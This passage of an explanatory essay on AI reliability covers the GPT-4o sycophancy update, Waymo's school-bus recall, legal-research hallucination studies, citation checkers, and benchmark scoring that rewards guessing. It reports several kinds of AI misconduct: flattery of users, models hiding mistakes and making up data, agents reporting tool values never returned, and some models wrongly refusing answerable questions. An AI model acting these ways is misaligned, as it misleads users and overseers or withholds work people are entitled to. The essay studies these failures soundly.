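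Fact editing comes closest to correcting a line of code. Suppose a company replaces its chief executive, Okafor, with Lind. Researchers have methods to find the weights that most affect how a model completes "The chief executive of the company is" and change them so that it answers "Lind". But the edited model may fail to answer when asked which company Lind runs, because the edit changed the association in only one direction. A large number of edits may also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the edited facts.

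Targeted changes sometimes work, as when outside groups removed censorship from DeepSeek-R1. But any developer who makes such a change has to decide how much testing is enough.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose the shop's developer changes the chatbot, asks it 300 refund questions and sees no wrong answers. If the true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

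(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

It takes about 300 tests without a failure to rule out an error rate above 1%, which for the shop would mean ten wrong answers a week. One failure in those 300 tests would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

Shorter test runs can easily mislead. If the change cut the error rate from 5% to 0.5%, the developer would still see 100 clean tests about six times in ten. She might announce that the error was gone while five customers a week continued to get the wrong return period.

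The formula is also optimistic, because real tests are rarely independent or typical of what customers ask. If the chatbot tends to give the same answer to the same question, asking 30 questions ten times each provides little more evidence than 30 tests, and the limit is closer to 10%. Developers also tend to test questions that failed before, which they have just trained the model to answer. A developer who keeps adjusting the model until it passes a fixed set of questions has shown mainly that it can pass that set.

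These limits apply only to the failure the tests look for. If a chatbot answers three hundred refund questions correctly after a change, that provides no evidence about whether the change made it ruder.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

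The cause lay in training. During reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, "reward signals" score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable replies because users sometimes prefer them. The update also made other changes, including to memory and the freshness of the training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had the model, the data and the training records, but it still presented this as an early assessment.

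The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no specific test for it, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

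According to the account, OpenAI at the time used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress, and a poor result did not normally stop a launch. After the incident, it promised to treat hallucination and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch.

OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Companies that keep the old weights can undo a bad update almost as easily as programmers can undo bad code. But the rollback also removed whatever the update had improved, and the earlier version, though more balanced, was not free of flattery. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would also refine its training techniques and standing instructions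 to steer the model away from sycophancy.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". OpenAI handled the incident much as that label suggests, with a timeline, a rollback and a list of lessons. But the label describes the cause less well, because OpenAI never identified a single faulty part that it could fix while keeping the rest of the update.

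### Waymo and the stopped school buses

A second case involves an error that is much rarer and easier to define. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to remain stopped. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, found that its cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove past it. Like chatbots, the cars' driving software relies on trained models.

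Waymo described the cause in a filing to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already included features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on. This was a regression, because the features had not caused this behaviour before.

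At first the repair went much as it would for an ordinary bug. Waymo dated the first known case to 22 September and identified the cause in October. After successful tests, it installed new software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, the last on 14 November, and no collisions. In December it filed a formal recall, although the cars already had the update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

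But the violations continued. On 20 November, the Austin school district wrote to Waymo that five had occurred since the company's assurance on 5 November that the updates were in place (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Some of those may have involved cars without the new software, since Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November. The installation delay can't explain a video from 1 December, in which a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute (Fox Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*).

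In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot, and the company tested two cars there for four hours. Two or three more violations followed. Even if the cars had met a bus 200 times that day without a mistake, their true failure rate could still have been as high as 1.5% under the 3/n rule. In January Waymo said in a statement in Carrier Management (2026) that its cars encountered school buses thousands of times a week across the United States. At 2,000 encounters a week, a 1.5% failure rate would mean 30 violations a week, more than Austin had recorded in five months. A test of that size could not have shown whether the software still had an error this rare.

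The pace of violations in Austin seems to have slowed. The district's November letter reported 19 violations in roughly the first three months of the school year, according to a regulator's email (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Five more followed in about eight weeks, bringing the total to 24 by mid-January. The Christmas holidays account for part of the difference.

In November 2026 the regulator opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo cars to assess whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). A query is not a finding that the fix failed (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026), and the regulator has kept the total number of incidents confidential.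 Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, a period that includes the summer holidays.

Most incidents came after the update, but that does not show that they became more frequent. The faulty release was widely on the road for about two months before Waymo finished the update, and the regulator's earlier evaluation stayed open for almost a year afterwards. The cars were also driving more. Waymo reported 10.7 million driverless miles in Austin by the end of 2025 and 21.1 million by the end of June 2026. If there had been 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next eleven, most would have come after the update even though the rate fell from ten a month to fewer than three.

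The later violations may also have had different causes. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, and its software sent a question to a remote human assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Waymo may well have removed the fault it found in October. But parents and the school district care about cars passing buses for any reason, so a company can truthfully report that it has fixed a bug while they still see the same error.

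Waymo's cars nevertheless have a strong overall safety record. Through June 2026, Waymo counted 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million driverless miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It found that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Their rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower overall but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

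It is less certain that the cars are still improving. The injury-crash rate in the figures up to December 2025 was 0.71, which implies a rate of about 0.6 for the miles added in the next six months. That difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The human benchmark also fell, probably because the mix of streets changed, and the gap between the cars and human drivers stayed at 82%. The evidence is clearest that the cars have a much lower injury-crash rate than human drivers, even though at least one well-known error kept occurring.

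Human drivers pass stopped school buses too. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000, and the district's transport director attributes the fall to fewer repeat offenders. A ticket can change how one driver behaves, while a fault in Waymo's software can repeat across the whole fleet until the company changes it. Once it does, the update reaches every car within days.

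For some other faults, Waymo has restricted where and when its cars drive while it works on the software. After cars entered closed construction zones on freeways, it limited freeway driving, and NHTSA listed the software remedy as still under development. A recall over flooded roads led to tighter weather limits and updated maps, but the permanent remedy was also still to come. Such restrictions can work immediately, since a car that stays off the freeway can't drive into a closed freeway lane, but they reduce service.

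### How different is ordinary software?

Ordinary software often violates the five assumptions too. Large programs contain code that nobody on the current team has read. Changes break old features so often that programmers invented regression tests to catch the breakage. When many computers exchange messages, a fault may appear once in a million runs and disappear when an engineer tries to reproduce it. The 3/n rule applies to a checkout program as much as to a chatbot if people test it only by running it and watching the results.

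The two kinds of program therefore differ in degree on several of these points. The biggest remaining difference comes after someone finds the cause of an error. The shop's programmer can change one comparison in the checkout code and explain from the code why an order of £50 will now always get free delivery. A developer who fine-tunes a model can't explain her fix in a comparable way, so she has to rely on tests.

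Engineers build dependable systems from parts that sometimes fail, and one reader of *AI Is Not Software* argued that they can do the same with AI. The reader's example was an electric truck with two sets of steering motors, controllers and power supplies. If each set independently fails on one trip in 1,000, both fail on the same trip only once in a million trips. Ordinary code can also monitor a model and switch control to something safer, such as the brakes, when the model's confidence is low.

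This is good engineering, but it depends on the parts failing independently. Two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the second copy adds much less protection than a second steering motor would. In Austin on 12 January, the outer layer was a person, and the error got through because that person was wrong too.

Developers have permanently removed some AI failures, usually by using ordinary code for part of the job. If a product sends every sum to a calculator and displays the result directly, the model can no longer get the arithmetic wrong, although it may still set up the wrong sum. Similarly, code can keep a reply in a fixed format by restricting which tokens the model can produce. Open-ended tasks, such as drafting a legal argument, have fewer parts that code can handle completely.

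Research into how models work internally may eventually allow more precise repairs. Researchers can already find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts, and can change its output by strengthening or weakening them. If they found the pattern that leads a model to invent court cases, they might be able to suppress it without retraining. They would first need to know what else the pattern does, because suppressing it could also stop the model from writing a realistic fictional case for a law exam. They would also need to rule out other causes of the same error. Until they can do that by inspecting the model, they will have to rely on tests.

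## The belief that instructions or source lookup will stop fabrication

A lawyer who uses a chatbot can't retrain it, but she can add "do not invent cases" to her request or switch to a product that searches a legal database before it answers. Both measures reduce fabrication, greatly in some tests. The remaining errors differ because an instruction mostly makes a model answer less often, while a search gives it better material to answer from.

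### Telling the model not to make things up

Developers fine-tune models to follow instructions, so asking a model to be honest about uncertainty makes replies such as "I can't identify a case on this point" more likely. But the instruction adds no information about which legal cases exist.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested 12 openly available models on 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific research and medicine. A third of the questions had a well-known source, a third had only an obscure one, and a third had none because Naboulsi had invented the thing they asked about. Each model answered every question twice, once with no instruction and once with an instruction to say if it was not certain a source existed, rather than guess. The table shows the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

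| Questions | No instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known source exists | 16% | 11% |
| Only an obscure source exists | 29% | 8% |
| No source exists | 55% | 14% |
| All law questions | 18% | 8% |
| All medical questions | 44% | 15% |

Where no source existed, the instruction prevented about three quarters of the fabrications, mostly because the models cited less. The share of answers that cited anything fell from 68% to 32%. These figures mean that about half of the answers with citations included a fabricated one before the instruction, and about a third still did afterwards.

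The models were fairly small and had no access to a database, so their rates are weak evidence about current commercial products. The instruction helped some models far more than others. Naboulsi used a language model with web search to judge most of the citations. A person checked a sample and found that about 80% of the model's "fabricated" verdicts were right.

A prompt can also increase fabrication. When Naboulsi asked for at least two academic citations, the estimated share of answers containing a fabrication rose from 34% to 74% in the nine models that developers had fine-tuned. Lawyers ask for citations all the time. Naboulsi did not test a prompt that both demands sources and forbids guessing.

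*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that an instruction to abstain had a larger effect on three older OpenAI models. Without the instruction, they hallucinated on 30% to 50% of test items. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hallucinated on none and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 6%, but the two GPT-4o models also declined 10% of the questions they should have answered. On a harder set of questions with no supporting text, GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained only 62% of the time, while the other two always did.

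Explicit instructions don't guarantee a true answer even when the model can produce one. *HACK* (2025) took questions that models normally answered correctly every time and varied the prompt. The models then gave false answers to 3% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model and the question set, and some of these errors occurred when the prompt explicitly asked for truthfulness.

Models can also be too cautious. In tests on questions about images, *Dr. No* (2026) found that an abstention instruction made models better at declining unanswerable questions, but their accuracy on answerable questions collapsed on one of two test sets. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) found that moving an instruction within the prompt could reverse its effect in some models. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that, in one test, Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest hallucination rate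 among the answers it attempted, but wrongly refused 57% of the answerable questions. A vendor could truthfully advertise the low hallucination rate and leave out the refusal rate.

### How a lookup works, and how it goes wrong

In retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation, a model searches documents and answers from what it finds. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare it to working with the book open. Without retrieval, a model asked when a court decided an obscure case may give any realistic year. With it, the software can find the case record and give the model the right year.

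Suppose a paralegal asks whether a landlord in Ohio can turn away a tenant with a guide dog. The software turns her question into a query, searches a database, selects a few passages and adds them to the model's input. The model writes an answer and the product attaches citations. Each step can fail even if every document in the database is genuine.

| Step | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
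| Query | The question contains a mistake or omits a fact that matters | She doesn't mention that the landlord lives in the building |
| Search | Similar wording outranks legal relevance | The top result is about guide dogs in restaurants |
| Selection | The software keeps a ruling that doesn't apply and drops the one that does | It keeps a Texas case |
| Answer | The model misreads the passage or follows patterns from its training instead | It gives the usual rule and misses Ohio's exception |
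| Citation | The product attaches a real case to a statement the case doesn't support | The Texas case appears as authority for Ohio law |

Magesh and colleagues found real examples of most of these failures. They asked one tool a question that wrongly assumed Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage. The tool accepted the premise and added more false information. Another tool described abortion law using a standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a real case that no court had overturned, but that case had relied on the old standard.

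They also asked Lexis+ AI, a product of the legal publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure case by a different judge, probably because of the shared name "Luther". Checking only that the cited case exists would not have caught this error.

A model given the right passage may still not use it. *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models descriptions of unusual business processes and asked them to model each process as described, but they sometimes produced the usual version instead. A strict instruction to keep to the supplied text reduced clear cases of this from 27 to 13, and from 20 to 10 when the input was an event log. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) documents a related problem in agents, which stated values that their tools had never returned. *Unmediated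 AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) notes that a model connected to a database may also corrupt the details of a reference while processing the search results.

Practitioners have noticed that AI tools can misuse real cases as well as invent them. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a US public defender described asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer might sound reasonable and cite a case, "but when you read the case", it doesn't support the answer.

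### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Companies that sold legal research tools presented retrieval as the answer to fabrication. According to the 2024 preprint of Magesh and Surani's *Hallucination-Free?*, Casetext wrote of "eliminating" hallucinations, its buyer Thomson Reuters wrote of avoiding them, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in Westlaw's research tool. None of the companies published test results to support these claims.

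Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test of legal research tools that look up sources. They tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and used GPT-4 without a lookup for comparison. They publicly registered their 202 questions before the test, so they couldn't pick questions after seeing which ones the tools failed. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned law that differs between places or had changed, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers pasted the questions into each product and graded the answers by hand.

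An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained false information or claimed that a source supported a statement when it didn't. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

The three tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did. Westlaw's tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. It answered 42% of the questions accurately, while Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, so its lower hallucination rate came partly from answering less.

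With about 200 questions, a measured rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 12% to 22%, and a measured rate of 33% with a true rate of roughly 27% to 40%. Magesh and colleagues designed the questions to probe errors that retrieval might not prevent, so a law firm asking routine questions might see fewer errors. Even so, rates this high are far from "nearly zero".

Whether the vendors' claims were false depends on how "hallucination" is defined. LexisNexis promised hallucination-free linked citations, and its tool did link to real documents. One Thomson Reuters executive apparently used "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another used it for any plausible but completely false response. Magesh and colleagues object that, under the narrow definition, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would be free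 of hallucinations. They consider a misused real case potentially more dangerous than an invented one, because a lawyer has to read the case to see the problem.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a citation supports a legal claim only if the source has authority in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and for that particular point, so evaluators should grade the link between claim and source. By that standard, a lookup can find the right case without showing that it supports the claim, which is the hardest part of the work.

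### What newer tests have found

Results since the 2024 tests by Magesh and colleagues are better in some respects. *VLAIR* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, compared three specialist legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with lawyers who used no generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions, and lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing which product had written them.

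All four products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy. On the overall score, which also covered the quality of sources and presentation, they scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT, which could search the web, was as accurate as the specialist tools but scored six points below their average for the quality of its sources. Questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction lowered scores by an average of 14 points. The lawyers also made errors, which is relevant to anyone who refuses to use these tools because they sometimes err.

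Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing from these results, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, which could make the published scores look better than the market as a whole. At least one of the participants is also a Vals AI customer.

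*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer Westlaw and Lexis products on a harder task. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law across the US states, such as whether a given state has a programme that helps unemployed people start a business. The publishers market their tools for this kind of fifty-state survey.

| System | Accuracy | Share of its "yes" answers that were right | Share of true "yes" cases it found |
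|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw's tool tended to report laws that didn't exist. For example, it answered that Alaska could recover overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits and cited unrelated sections of the code. The Lexis tool missed most of the existing laws. A lawyer would need to check each tool differently, by opening the sections Westlaw cited and searching for states Lexis left out.

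STARA, a research system built by some of the same researchers, did much better, partly because it keeps each provision together with its definitions and cross-references. The team found that many of STARA's apparent mistakes were omissions in the reference answers, which government lawyers had compiled over months. After correction, STARA's accuracy rose to 92%. The team did not make the same corrections to the commercial tools' scores, so the real gap may be smaller. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per query, so the team had to cut most of the background from each question.

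Neither study repeats the earlier one, so they can't show whether the 17% to 33% range has fallen. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) criticizes evaluations of legal AI for appearing slowly while the products change fast, and for each covering only particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time. I expect current products to do better than the 2024 versions on ordinary questions. The evidence on fifty-state surveys indicates that good retrieval design matters a great deal and that a well-known brand doesn't guarantee it.

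### When the right source is missing

Retrieval sometimes finds nothing suitable, perhaps because no court has decided the point, and a good research assistant would then say so. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested whether models do this on 5,314 passages from US court opinions. In each passage, a judge cites a case and summarises its holding (what the case decided). The test removes the summary and asks the model to pick it from five candidates.

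Demir added a sixth option, that none of the candidates was right. In 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option the right answer. Six ordinary language models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. Demir gave the same test to four "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the passages where none was right, but it abstained on 26% of those where the right holding was present. No ordinary language model abstained on more than 8% of the latter.

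Either rate alone is misleading. Demir's figures work out as follows for every 100 passages, about 31 of which had no correct holding. The first column includes cases where the model correctly chose "none".

| System | Right | Wrong holding | Needless abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50 | 48 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78 | 19 | 3 |
| Jev | 64 | 18 | 18 |
| Gemini, accepted only if a decision model agrees | 78 | 9 | 13 |

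Jev is better than Gemini at noticing that the right holding is missing, but worse at recognising it when it is present. Over the whole test, it therefore gave almost as many wrong holdings as Gemini and abstained needlessly six times as often. Qwen3-8B, a small untrained model, chose wrong holdings in only 22% of the passages where no holding was right, but declined to answer in 58% of those where one was.

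For a given model, the user trades wrong citations against needless lookups by setting a threshold. If a decision model gives a 40% probability that no holding fits, the software will abstain with a threshold of 30% and answer with a threshold of 50%. Lowering the threshold prevents more wrong citations but causes more needless lookups. The model's skill determines how many needless lookups the user must accept to avoid each wrong citation.

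Combining two models gave a better tradeoff. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when a decision model called pplx-decider picked the same option, and sent the rest to a person. Suppose a wrong citation is k times as bad as a needless lookup. Counting each needless lookup as one unit of harm, the total per 100 passages is 18.4k + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4k + 12.7 for the pair. The pair is better whenever k is above about 1.1, and a lawyer who risks a court penalty would surely set k far higher. At k = 10, the best setup for most pairs cut wrong citations to about 2% or less, but it sent more than half of the passages to a person.

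Demir tested mostly cheap models on their lowest reasoning settings, with one prompt and a multiple-choice format, so stronger models might do better. Real research also goes wrong in ways the test doesn't cover, such as when the closest case has been overruled. But any model that is sometimes unsure would still have to trade wrong answers against missing ones.

### What citation checkers catch

A citation checker examines a finished document. It can check whether a case exists or whether the case supports the statement it is cited for, which are very different tasks.

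Ordinary code can do most of the work of checking whether a cited case exists by looking up its volume, page and name in a database. If a product displays only citations that pass, and the database is complete, its users should almost never see an invented case. This is one of the few AI reliability problems that has something close to a fix, and a law firm without such a check is tolerating an error it could largely remove.

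The lookup has to check more than whether a source exists. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, describe a model that cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348. That page exists, but it belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*, so a program that checks only the page number would pass it. References to research papers need the same care. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that when models cited a real paper, they often got the first author right and invented the co-authors.

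Databases also contain mistakes. In 2023 a New York judge attached an invented case to his decision about the lawyers who had cited it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), both Westlaw and Lexis imported the fake case's full text and added links to the citations inside it, which led to other invented cases. They removed it within days, but until then a lawyer checking the case could have found it in either database. Both now put warnings on decisions that discuss such citations.

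Checking whether a case supports a claim requires reading the case. Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 excerpts, most from real briefs, and planted errors in many of them. They then tested how well AI found the errors in 390 of the excerpts. Their agents could search legal databases and the web, and took up to 30 steps per excerpt. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors overall with these tools and 58% without them.

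| Planted error | What the agents found |
|---|---|
| Case doesn't exist, or name and citation don't match | More than 80%, for all but the weakest model |
| Quotation altered by a word or two | 95% for GPT-5, about half for weaker models |
| Real case misdescribed | 83% for GPT-5, about half for weaker models |
| Wrong page number | 53% for GPT-5, which did best |

A strong model can therefore catch most misdescribed cases, but a cheap one can't. GPT-5 still missed about one in six, and real misdescriptions may be subtler than planted ones. Real misdescriptions are also common. In 933 of the 2,203 court matters on a public tracker that Demir cites, someone had cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support.

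GPT-5 found more errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error, so a lawyer would spend more than half of her checking time on false alarms. Claude Code, an Anthropic agent running the model Opus 4.8, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its flags were correct. In a careful brief with few mistakes, false alarms would make up a larger share of both agents' flags. Some flags outside the planted errors were still useful, including more than ten citation typos that lawyers had made years before these tools existed.

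More computing time would help, since GPT-5 ran out of steps before reaching many of the citations it missed. Better models would probably help too. But neither would give the checker documents it can't access. Liu and colleagues gave the agents CourtListener, a free archive of US court opinions that lacks some cases and many page numbers. Of the 132 genuine citations in the test that returned no result there, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% as errors and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%.

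An American who represents herself without a Westlaw or Lexis subscription can also search the free archive for a real case, find nothing, and have no way to tell it from an invented one. Checking is easier in Canada, where the free database CanLII has nearly all court decisions since 2001. One tribunal there remarked that finding out whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

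## The belief that the next model will solve the problem

A lawyer who has learned that instructions and database searches don't prevent every error may still expect the next model to do so. New models usually make fewer mistakes than old ones, so this belief is more reasonable than thinking a programmer can find the bug. Company leaders have also predicted when the problem would be solved, and several of those dates have passed.

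### Forecasts and the record

In June 2023, at a university in New Delhi, the computer scientist Ganesh Bagler asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about hallucinations. According to O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will ...*, Altman thought that OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, which meant between December 2024 and June 2025. By then, he said, "we won't still talk about these".

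In the same month, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, offered to bet $25,000 against him and wrote that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time. Crovitz, who co-runs the news-rating company NewsGuard, retold the exchange in *AI gets accurate* and predicted that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024, reasoning that the businesses and governments paying for AI insist on trustworthy information.

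Altman was half right. Some hallucinations, including invented legal citations, became much rarer by his deadline, but people still talk about them. In September 2025 Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, wrote that hallucinations persisted even in the most advanced systems. In a 2026 Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, unreliability was the most common concern about AI. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*).

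Whether Suleyman was right depends on the test. OpenAI checks its models on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and publishes the results in system cards. Aigazine, summarising OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* from December 2025, reports that 7.3% of answers from GPT-5's "Thinking" version contained at least one major error, which easily meets a 20% standard. The specialist legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested in 2024 hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, so some would pass and others would fail. Marcus objected that nobody should accept medical information that is wrong 20% of the time, whatever the definition.

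Researchers were more cautious than the company leaders. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened a panel of 24 researchers and surveyed 475 more, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). AAAI (2025) reported that around 60% of respondents disagreed that either factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved. Some of the other 40% may have had no firm view, and "soon" could mean one year or ten. Some respondents suggested that the field should aim to reduce risk instead of trying to "solve" factuality.

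The panel called factuality "far from solved", citing SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI (*Introducing SimpleQA*, 2024). In December 2024, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of them correctly. More recent forecasts are also divided. In early 2026, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 40% chance that hallucinations would be "a fixed problem" by the end of 2028 (*Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*).

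### Errors that a better model can learn to avoid

Whether a new model removes an error depends partly on what caused it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, although the correct answer is 1. Two other assistants did no better, with answers as high as 7.

Models have trouble counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because they process the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as individual letters. But counting letters follows a rule that a model can learn. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and reliably reaches the correct answer, 1. Someone who predicted in 2024 that the next model would fix letter counting was right.

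Birthdays don't follow a rule like that. The bound described earlier ties a model's error rate on birthdays to the share of birthdays that appear exactly once in its training text. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who wanted to estimate how much of a population a sample had missed.

Suppose the training text states a birthday 1,000 times. Einstein's accounts for many of these, but 200 belong to people whose birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary. By Turing's estimate, about 200 of the next 1,000 birthdays would belong to people the text had not yet mentioned. The model has no information about those people, but pretraining has taught it how often a date follows "was born on", so it produces one. A random date is wrong 364 times out of 365, so the error rate is close to the share of facts seen once.

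More training text helps with some people whose birthdays appeared only once, because a second obituary or a biography repeats the date. But it also brings in new people who are mentioned only once, so a larger model may get far more birthdays right and still make some up. Connecting the model to a search engine helps more, because it can look up the date. Kalai and colleagues add that search doesn't stop a model from miscounting letters, and that a model may still guess when the search finds no clear answer.

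A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", without knowing any more birthdays. Developers can teach it to do so after pretraining. Why, then, do models still guess after years of work on the problem?

### Scoring that rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of guessing a birthday correctly therefore scores 0.2 points on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. Guessing has a higher average score than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

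A large enough penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining score better than an unlikely guess. If a wrong answer loses one point, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. For that guess, any penalty above a quarter of a point is enough.

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 30, Model A outputs "I don't know", while Model B guesses and gets 6 right and 24 wrong. On plain accuracy, B wins 76 to 70. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, A wins 70 to 52. A developer who picks the model with the highest accuracy will release B, which gives 24 more wrong answers than A.

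Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

They propose that each question should state a confidence target, t, and a matching penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then gains from answering when

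p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0,

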